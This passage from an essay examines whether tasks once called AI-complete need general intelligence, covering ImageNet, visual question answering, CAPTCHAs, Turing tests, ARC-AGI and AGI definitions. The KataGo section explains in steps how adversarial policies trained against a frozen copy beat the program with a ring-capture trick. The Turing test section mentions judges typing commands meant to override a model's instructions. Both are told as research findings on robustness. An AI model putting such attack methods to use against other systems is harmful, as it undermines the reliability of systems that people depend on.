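where the sum runs over the positions (a, b) in the grid. Take a filter just three pixels wide, with weights −1, 0 and 1. On pixels of brightness 10, 10 and 50 it gives 40, and on three equal pixels it gives 0, so it responds where the picture changes from dark to light. The network applies the same filter everywhere, so it can detect an edge in any position with very few weights. A unit connected to every pixel of a colour picture 224 pixels square would need 150,528 weights, whereas a three-by-three colour filter needs 27.

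Later layers apply filters to the results of earlier ones and respond to more complex shapes. The last layer scores each possible label. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the network's mistakes on labelled pictures, so nobody has to specify what a dog looks like. Yann LeCun, who developed such networks in the 1980s, says in *Helping robots see the big picture* that researchers then had neither the computers nor the data to train them on this scale.

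ImageNet supplied the data. It is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand, and from 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest with about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A program could suggest five labels for each photograph and was wrong only if none of them matched. The allowance was fair, since a photograph may show several objects and the official label names only one. The winners' error rates, from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), fell as follows:

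| Year | Winner's error (%) |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 |
| 2011 | 25.8 |
| 2012 | 16.4 |
| 2013 | 11.7 |
| 2014 | 6.7 |
| 2015 | 3.57 |
| 2017 | 2.25 |

The winners of the ImageNet competition in 2010 and 2011 relied on visual features designed by engineers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a convolutional network that had 60 million parameters. Its error was 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the next best team. A year later most entrants were using convolutional networks.

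The organisers estimated human error at 5.1 per cent from 1,500 of the photographs. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a network with an error of 4.94 per cent, but added that this did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. Many of the human errors came from confusing similar categories, which include 120 breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. Lumley (2015) recounts that Karpathy tried the task himself and only just beat a network that was particularly good at dog breeds.

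Networks could name an object without understanding the scene. Labelling Karpathy's photograph "suit" would be correct, and would require no knowledge of scales, mirrors or embarrassment. A network might even have based the label on the surroundings rather than the object. These networks were narrow systems, so they show that labelling photographs doesn't require general intelligence. But the Jargon File's claim was about seeing as well as a person does, and Karpathy's post had mentioned ImageNet as an example of how little the field was attempting.

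### A task proposed as AI-complete

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *VQA* that a program could write reasonable captions for pictures from a rough impression of the scene and statistics about which words tend to occur together. Captioning had looked like a better test of understanding, but they wrote that it "may not be as 'AI-complete' as desired". They proposed visual question answering, in which a program receives a picture and a question, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this a vegetarian pizza?", and usually has to reply in one to three words.

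The researchers who introduced visual question answering wanted an AI-complete task to require knowledge from more than one field, such as vision and language, and to be easy to score. Neither condition is about general intelligence, and easy scoring is merely convenient. A survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2016), also called the task "truly AI-complete" because it draws on more than one kind of knowledge. A program that combines vision with language is broader than one that only labels photographs, but it may still be useless for anything except answering questions about pictures. Visual question answering is therefore a weak example of an AI-completeness claim, even though its inventors used the term.

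To build the test, Agrawal and colleagues asked workers to write three questions about each of some 205,000 photographs. The workers' instructions were to stump an imaginary "smart robot" with questions that any person could easily answer by looking at the picture. Ten other people then answered each question. If n of them gave the same answer as the program, the program scored n/3, up to a maximum of 1. Average scores, in per cent, were:

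| | Question only | Question and picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40.8 | 83.3 |
| Best program of each kind | 50.4 | 57.8 |

Seeing the picture raised people's scores by more than 42 points and the program's by about 7. Without the picture, the program did better than people, because it had learned from hundreds of thousands of examples which answers usually went with which questions. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that their best program did as well as a child of 4.74 years, but they based this on adults' guesses about how old someone would have to be to answer each question.

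*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) gave examples of how well a program could guess answers from the wording of the questions alone. "Tennis" was correct for 41 per cent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" for 39 per cent of those beginning "How many". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87 per cent. The workers who wrote the questions could see the pictures, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower unless they can see one.

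Goyal and colleagues rebalanced the test by pairing pictures, much as the Winograd schemas pair sentences. For each question they showed workers 24 pictures similar to the original and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A program that ignores the pictures therefore gets at least one of each pair wrong. The program that had won the 2016 contest scored 60.4 per cent on the old questions and 54.2 per cent on the new set. Training it on the whole new set raised its score to 59.1 per cent.

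The repair was incomplete. For 22 per cent of the questions, workers found no suitable picture among the 24, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. After training on the new set, a program that saw only the questions still scored 43 per cent. *Quantifying and Alleviating the Language Prior Problem in Visual Question Answering* (2019) found that "2" was still the answer to 27 per cent of the "how many" questions in the new training data.

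### CAPTCHAs

Some researchers had used the gap between human and machine vision to design CAPTCHAs, tests that websites set to keep out automated programs, for instance by asking visitors to read a distorted word. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues argued in *CAPTCHA* that a well-designed test would be useful whether or not programs could pass it. They required that any program that often passed the test could be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agreed was hard. A website could therefore use the test to tell people from machines until someone wrote such a program, which would mean that a hard problem in AI had been solved.

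The gap between people's and programs' pass rates doesn't have to be large. If a program passes one time in ten, a website that asks for two passes in a row cuts its chance to one in a hundred, while a person who passes 95 per cent of the time still has about a 90 per cent chance. Von Ahn and colleagues also required the test's code to be public, so that nobody could pass just by getting hold of a secret list of answers.

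Image CAPTCHAs no longer reliably separate people from programs. Reading even slightly distorted text was long an open problem in machine vision, and neural networks now do it routinely, so researchers did solve a hard problem by the 2003 definition. But "hard" in that definition only means that researchers at the time believed the problem was hard. A CAPTCHA also has to use problems that a computer can generate and mark by itself. Narrow systems do best on problems like these, where a computer can check the result, as it can in chess.

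Von Ahn and colleagues expected programs to catch up. They remarked that researchers had eventually solved most AI problems that were precisely stated and publicised, such as chess. This is a short version of the track-record argument, but it covers only precisely stated problems like reading a distorted word, so it doesn't apply to understanding Karpathy's photograph.

### What current models can and cannot see

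Most programs that now answer questions about pictures are vision-language models, which are large language models that also accept images. A network converts the image into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the vectors for the words. The model can therefore apply what it learned from text, such as how scales work, to what a picture shows.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All six were good at recognising objects, telling similar things apart and counting, and they read text in images nearly as well as people or better. They had also become good at locating objects, formerly a job for specialised programs. They were less consistent at solving visual logic puzzles and judging three-dimensional structure.

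Scores on academic tests are very high. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites 92.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU, a set of 11,500 college-level questions with images. It also cites an earlier finding that models could score 42.9 per cent on MMMU without seeing the images, much as programs had done on the first visual question answering test.

Chen and colleagues wrote 388 questions to test vision with as little help from language as possible. The questions were modelled on children's textbooks and developmental tests, and involve spotting a small difference, following a line through a tangle or imagining a shape from another side. Adults scored 94.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model, scored 49.7, about 20 points below six-year-olds in a pilot study, and GPT-5.2 scored 34.4. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle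 easily* reports that the best model scored 20.5 per cent at counting stacked blocks, while people scored 100.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the models struggle partly because they have to reason in words. A person solves a maze by tracing a path with a pencil, and a verbal description of the maze leaves out most of what is needed to solve it. When the researchers asked image generators to draw the solutions instead, the results were promising for tracing paths, though still unreliable.

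The gap was wider still in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). Its tasks require a viewer to scan a whole picture carefully or follow something through it step by step, for example to count separate regions. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of 85 problems, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Each task had only five problems, so the scores for single tasks mean little, but the overall difference is too large to be explained by luck. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, so the gap may since have narrowed.

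Models are also still uneven at understanding a scene in Karpathy's sense. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares a decade of programs that describe pictures, cites evidence that most leading models were well behind people at understanding sarcasm, even when they could detect what was in the picture.

No machine has yet matched human sight in every respect, so the claim that this requires general intelligence has not been fully tested. But when models miscount blocks, the cause is probably not a lack of general intelligence. The models can answer college-level questions in thirty subjects, and infants understand by three or four months that a hidden object still exists, long before they can do most of what people mean by general intelligence. This is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do badly at what small children do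 easily. A model that caught up on these tests would see better but might not be any more general.

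## When a task counts as solved

The second premise of the track-record argument is that machines have solved the tasks people called AI-complete. Whether that is true depends on what "solved" means. It may mean that a machine

1. beats the best people in a match,
2. scores as well as ordinary people on a benchmark,
3. keeps its score on fresh items, or on items unlike those it trained on,
4. withstands an opponent who searches for its failures, or
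5. does the whole job in ordinary use, including the parts that are awkward to test.

A machine can meet some of these standards and fail others. Translation software is useful every day, but a determined person can find sentences it mistranslates. Watson beat two quiz champions but performed poorly when used to advise doctors. The table shows how the best-known systems have done. A dash means the standard doesn't apply to the task.

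| Task | Match | Benchmark | Fresh items | Search for failures | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes (1997) | – | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Go | Yes (2016) | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Translation | Unclear | Often | Often | No | Partly |
| *Jeopardy!* | Yes (2011) | – | New clues only | Unclear | No |
| SQuAD | – | Yes (2018) | No | No | – |
| Winograd schemas | – | Nearly (2019) | Mixed | Unclear | – |
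| Labelling photographs | – | Yes (2015) | Mixed | No | Often |

For translation, the benchmark compares machines with hired professionals, not with ordinary people. The failures on SQuAD are those of programs from 2017.

The fairest standard is the one the claimant set. Hofstadter's claim about chess depends on matches, which machines have won. The Jargon File's standard was seeing as well as a human, which involves nearly every column, and no machine has done that yet. Bar-Hillel's was the work of a qualified translator, which machines now match in many language pairs but not in Maasai. The second premise is true for the two games but only partly true for language and vision.

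### A trick that beats the best Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns much as AlphaZero does. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own moves. It searched ahead using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

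The first adversary won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They trained another adversary, which found a real weakness in KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a small group, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games. At ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games, though KataGo then needs more than an hour for each move on a good home computer.

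The adversary is a bad Go player. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, shows that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it easily. The collection also records how Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, repeated the adversary's trick. Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server. He captured the ring in the other game too, but the program had enough points left to win. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional could expect to beat anyone.

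In December 2022, KataGo's training run began to include a small number of games that started from such positions. That stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won 47 per cent of its games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each:

- KataGo's developer added more hand-picked positions to its training. The version of May 2024 still lost 56 per cent of games to a new ring attack, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
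- Tseng and colleagues put an adversary and a defender through nine rounds in which each trained against the other. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the fault lay in looking at the board one patch at a time. The new program lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

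Defending against any one attack took few resources and worked well. But the defended programs then lost to slightly different rings, which people find no harder to handle than the original.

One could conclude that machines never mastered Go. Amateurs easily learn to tell when a ring of stones is in danger. A program that can't do this after enormous amounts of training has arguably mastered only the positions that good players normally reach. A LessWrong post was first titled *Go has been un-solved*, but its author renamed it *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* after readers objected to the word "solved".

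The other reading is that people have blind spots too. A comment on the same post estimates that vulnerable large rings arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play gives a program little practice with them. No human champion has had to play, without being able to learn from the games, against an opponent that trained for months to find their weaknesses. Such an opponent would probably find some.

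David Wu, who created KataGo, told Scientific American that strong Go programs are superhuman on average but not in the worst cases, which is probably the best description. Those worst-case failures do not vindicate the claim that Go needs general intelligence, because the people who came close to making that claim had ordinary victories over champions in mind. But a strong human player who lost a ring this way would work out what had happened and avoid it next time, whereas the program on the Go server lost its ring in all fifteen games. If mastering Go includes recovering from an unfamiliar trick, general intelligence might help, but it might not be necessary, since Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks could also work.

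### What a score measures

KataGo's record against people did not reveal its weakness, and a high benchmark score can mislead in the same way. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Legg and Hutter write in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that a test of intelligence should capture intelligence "and not some related quantity". They explain that IQ tests may be valid for people but not for machines, because a machine could combine one procedure for number sequences with another for verbal analogies, get a respectable score and be nearly useless at everything else.

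Machines often get high scores on invalid tests through shortcut learning, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues described in 2020. A shortcut is a rule that works on the items in a test but fails under other conditions. For example, a network that learned to recognise cows from ordinary photographs may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Answering "2" to any question that begins "How many" is also a shortcut. Shortcuts are easy to miss because researchers usually take the training and test items from the same source, so a rule that works on one set works on the other. Items from a different source are more likely to expose a shortcut.

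The problem of judging ability from correct answers is older than computers. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) mentions Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out answers with his hoof and stopped when he saw his questioner relax. In the same piece, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that there are still no adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She proposes adapting those that psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain their answers either.

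Even with a valid test, someone has to choose a passing score. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), Zhan, Zhao and colleagues note that researchers considered the Winograd schemas beaten when a program got 90 per cent right, but the Turing test beaten when chatbots fooled people 40 per cent of the time. They propose counting how many wrong answers a system gives before it finds a right one. This is useful when mistakes have serious consequences, but on a single task it measures the breadth of a system's abilities no better than accuracy does.

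### Passing the Turing test

Machines have since done much better than 40 per cent. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent of the time.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the harder version of the test that Turing proposed, in which a judge questions a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. They recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Some models received only brief instructions to appear human. Others also received a persona, a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, leaves out full stops and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The experiment also included ELIZA, a simple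 rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for comparison.

| Machine | Judges chose it as the human (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 |
| ELIZA | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 |

A machine passes the Turing test if judges cannot identify the person more often than they would by guessing. GPT-4.5 did better than that when prompted to adopt a persona, since judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person.

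The judges may not have been testing intelligence. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. Legg and Hutter mention an earlier contest in which a person failed the test because a judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and does not directly test intelligence.

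"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" argues that GPT-4.5 probably didn't pass only through cheap tricks, because in every game it had to seem more human than an actual person. That is not a strong reason, because if judges go by style, a machine whose style seems more human will beat a person, and GPT-4.5 did half as well without its persona. But ELIZA's tricks persuaded fewer than one judge in four, so style without the ability to follow a conversation probably wouldn't have been enough.

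*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that these results come from short text conversations with strangers who were not recruited to be hostile. Half of the games had eight messages or fewer. The most successful judges made strange remarks to see how the witness would react, or typed commands meant to override a model's instructions, but few judges tried either. GPT-4.5 therefore met the benchmark standard without being tested very hard for failures. Shieber's defence of the Turing test relied on open-ended questioning, which is very limited in eight messages.

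### ARC-AGI

The computer scientist François Chollet designed a test meant to be hard to pass with narrow skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Engineers can give a system almost any amount of skill at one task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice, as AlphaZero's builders did for chess. Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for.

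His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising solutions should not help. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition based on these puzzles, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on a private set. In the harder second version, up to ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This does not show that an average person would solve them all.

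Programs' reported scores on the second version of ARC-AGI rose from about 3 per cent in May 2025 to 95 per cent in September 2026, though the later figure is OpenAI's own. The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then reach the goal. Their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people who completed the same level. The best program scored about 0.5 per cent at the release. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another.

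The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its private reasoning from one action to the next, and condensed the record of the game when it became too long. OpenAI had argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), on the grounds that the official set-up made an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, work out the game again before every action. With the features, that model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

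Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the set-up that kept its memory, 34 points more than its best score in the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own journalists, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard set-up. Astra's best score in that set-up was 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

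The standard set-up is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should succeed in it. The higher score is more relevant to whether a machine can do the task at all. Human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI did not design the memory features for these games. A score near 100 per cent is also well above the 48 per cent that OpenAI estimates the average human tester would have scored.

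ARC Prize still did not declare Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it had said when it released the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96 per cent of levels, but this measure of efficiency leaves out everything it learned in training, which Chollet's idea of efficiency was meant to take into account.

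### Moving the goalposts

A sceptic about AI-completeness may see three versions of ARC-AGI in seven years as moving the goalposts. If people can replace a test whenever a machine passes it, no result can count against the claim that a task needs general intelligence.

Defenders of the new tests reply that the old ones were poor proxies, and that people could see this only after a machine had passed them. This is often true, as it was of the Winograd schemas. It justifies replacing a test, but not pretending that nobody made a prediction about it. ARC Prize, for example, says it had expected the number of actions to remain a dividing line between people and machines, and that Astra crossed it.

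The timing of an objection also matters. In 2007, long before any language model passed the Turing test, Legg and Hutter reported that critics considered it a test of humanness, not intelligence, so people who say the same today have not changed the standard. By contrast, hardly anyone before 2016 said that a Go program also had to withstand an opponent trained against a frozen copy of it. That requirement is sensible but new, and a program that fails to meet it may still have refuted the old claim.

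Anyone who now claims that a task needs general intelligence could prevent most of these disputes by stating in advance:

- what the whole task is, including any parts a test would leave out, as Watson's match left out pictures and the host's instructions;
- which people a machine has to match, and how closely;
- where the test items will come from, and how the testers will keep them out of the machine's training data;
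- how hard an opponent may search for failures, and whether people will face the same search;
- what memory, tools and number of attempts the machine may have;
- what would show that a successful machine lacks general intelligence, and whether the claimant would then give up the claim.

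## Whether narrow or general systems solved the tasks

The third premise of the track-record argument is that the systems that solved the supposedly AI-complete tasks were not generally intelligent. Deep Blue plainly wasn't. For the language tasks the answer depends on what one makes of large language models, and partly on the word "narrow", which people apply to four different things:

- the method, if it works for only one kind of task, as a formula for scoring chess positions does;
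- the training data, if they cover a single activity;
- the finished system, if it can take on only one task, or a small family of tasks, unless somebody rebuilds it;
- the range of competence, if the system copes only with a few subjects or with familiar situations.

A finished system can be narrow and still be competent in many subjects. A translation network can only translate, but it can translate text about surgery, football or tax.

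| System | Method | Training data | Finished system | Range of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | General search, chess-only scoring and chips | Chess, with most weights set by hand | Narrow | Chess |
| Watson | Many language programs, tuned to quiz clues | Broad texts, but old clues for tuning | Narrow | Most subjects, short answers only |
| AlphaGo | Mostly general | Go | Narrow | Go, probably with blind spots |
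| AlphaZero | General for games with exact rules | Its own games | Narrow, one network per game | One game |
| ImageNet classifier | General | Labelled photographs | Narrow | 1,000 labels |
| Neural translation system | General | Translated text on many subjects | Narrow | Many subjects and often many languages |
| Language model of 2026 | General | Very broad | General | Very wide but uneven |

Narrow systems were enough for chess, Go and labelling photographs. In each of these tasks, the system chooses from a fixed set of answers, and its builders can easily score its choice. Translating text and answering the public's questions can involve any subject, and broadly trained systems now handle these tasks best. Watson's task falls in between, since its clues could be about any subject but always had one short answer.

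The pattern doesn't prove that open-ended language tasks need a general system, because language models have also had far more text, computing power and money than any network built only to translate.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that machines could eventually do nearly every task without anyone building a general agent. He proposed starting with a task and asking how to build a system to do it, as software engineers do, instead of imagining a mind and asking what it could do. A firm that wants translations and aircraft designs can use two separate services. Engineers can combine specialised services into broader ones, with some services coordinating others.

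If no suitable service exists, another service can develop one. Drexler divided this development work into smaller jobs, such as interpreting the request, suggesting a design, testing the result and improving it after use. A machine might learn to do each of these jobs. As more of them became automatic, the collection of services could cover almost any task, though no part of it would be an agent with open-ended goals of its own.

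Drexler also separated the capacity to learn from competence. A perfectly general learning procedure could learn any skill, but with limited time, information and computing power, any particular system will have learned only some of them. One of his examples was translation, a bounded job that takes in text and ends when the translated text is produced. Deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry might improve the result, but a well-optimised translator would use that knowledge only to translate. On this view, a translator could be a narrow system even if Bar-Hillel was right about how much it has to know.

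A collection of AI services that can develop a new service for any request looks very much like a general system. Drexler more or less agreed in a talk EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018). He said that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" plays the same role as "general" in AGI, and that he avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent. His thesis therefore counts against the need for a general *agent*, but it counts against AI-completeness claims only where one service, or a small group of them, can do the task without the rest of the collection.

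OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although the technology was far from anything he had anticipated. Companies now connect language models to search engines, code interpreters and other programs, which supports his judgment. But in 2019 he saw little reason to give a translation system the tasks of an AI developer, and some of the models that now translate best can also write machine-learning code.

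### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power eventually beat programs built around human knowledge. He attributed this to computation getting steadily cheaper. If its cost halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years and about 1,000 times as much after twenty, while a team's understanding of chess or grammar grows far more slowly.

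Besides chess and Go, Sutton cited a speech-recognition competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more computation. In vision, convolutional networks displaced hand-designed features. He thought that building in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but that progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning.

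Many AI-completeness claims went wrong partly because systems using search and learning could often do a task without the abilities that people use for it. Someone who lists everything a working scientist knows, and concludes that a machine will need all of it, may be making the same mistake.

Sutton simplifies the history. Deep Blue's builders set thousands of chess-specific weights by hand, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was first trained to imitate human players. More importantly, his lesson is about how to build systems, not how broad their abilities will be. The same approach produced both AlphaZero, which trained a separate player for each game, and language models, which handle many kinds of tasks. His lesson therefore supports optimism about automating science but not the third premise, since the system that general methods eventually produce for science might itself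 be general.

### The case that language models are already general

If current language models are generally intelligent, the third premise is false for translation and open-ended question answering. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig (2023) compared the models of that year to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but already general-purpose. They wrote that Deep Blue only played chess and SYSTRAN only translated, while language models were general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input, languages and ability to follow new instructions.

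Following new instructions is the most important of these abilities for the dispute. A user can describe a task, perhaps with a few examples, that no engineer prepared the model for, and the model will attempt it without any change to its weights. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give the example of asking for "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take". IBM and the producers of *Jeopardy!* excluded puzzles that needed this kind of explanation from Watson's match.

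In 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, four academics at the University of California San Diego, made a similar case in a comment for *Nature*. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, explains that they looked for breadth across subjects and real depth within them. They did not require perfection, a body or human-like workings, because no person has mastered every subject and Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on what his body could do. They then arranged the evidence in three levels:

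1. ordinary literacy and conversation, as in a Turing test;
2. expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields;
3. revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They concluded that the leading models had reached the first two levels. They thought it unreasonable to require the third of a machine, since hardly any human reaches it.

The history of machine translation gives some support to the claim that translation is AI-complete, meaning that it needs general intelligence. For sixty years machines translated much worse than professionals, and they began to rival professionals at about the time machines also began to write programs and answer questions about law. But the success of a general system doesn't show that translation needs one. The evidence would be stronger if engineers had put as much data and computing power into a system that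 could only translate, and it had still fallen short.

### What the critics say is missing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Agüera y Arcas and Norvig in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus later replied to the San Diego group in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant robust competence in many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that good benchmark scores don't establish this. They add that current models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to frame tasks and correct mistakes.

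They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In one experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. A reader who saw only the matching ratings would have missed this practical fault.

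Other parts of the reply are less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but that account measures intelligence by degree and sets no minimum that today's models could fail to meet. They also cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity gains depend on how firms use the technology as well as on what it can do. Their complaint about unfamiliar tasks is weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has completed nearly all the games in ARC-AGI-3, at least in the set-up that kept its memory.

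Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had distinguished two objections, one that a method won't produce AI and the other that a machine can't count as AGI unless it is built in a particular way. They thought passing a well-made test answers both. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the San Diego group's claim to functionalism, a theory of mind that he says has influenced thinking about AI since Turing. Critics who reject functionalism will still want to know how the machine works.

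According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. A score that is good evidence of wide ability in a person may therefore not be good evidence of it in a machine, as with SAINT and calculus. Her view is a reason to be wary of inferring general intelligence from expert-level scores, though the models may still have it.

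### An uneven profile

The most detailed attempt to measure the gap comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. Marcus is one of the authors. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and break this down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on a century of test results. Ten broad abilities count for ten points each:

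| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero for the ability to remember new things from one day to the next, and a well-educated adult without that ability would be in serious difficulty. It also lost points under retrieval for stating falsehoods. These results are consistent with a system that knows more than any person but lacks some abilities that nearly everyone has. However, they describe a model from August 2025, and a year later Hendrycks and colleagues' website still had no scores for its successors.

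The total of 57 is harder to interpret than the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets a high score in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Brett Reynolds, 2025) questions the equal weights, under which a system that can't retain anything would still earn nine points for scoring 90 per cent on speed.

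*A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on LessWrong, objects to the definition proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues. They ban external tools from the memory test because they think these tools mask a weakness. GPT-5's score of zero on that test is therefore unsurprising, but a model that can search its own stored notes may remember well enough for many jobs. The post also distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100 per cent from the claim that all of them would.

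Human cases support the objection. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still conversed normally and scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. Storing new memories is probably necessary for doing most jobs unaided, but not for everything that people call general intelligence.

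Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, uses a different idea of generality. In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Krakauer treated language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. A single underlying factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in 19 models' standardised scores on five benchmarks, compared with the usual 40 to 60 per cent for people.

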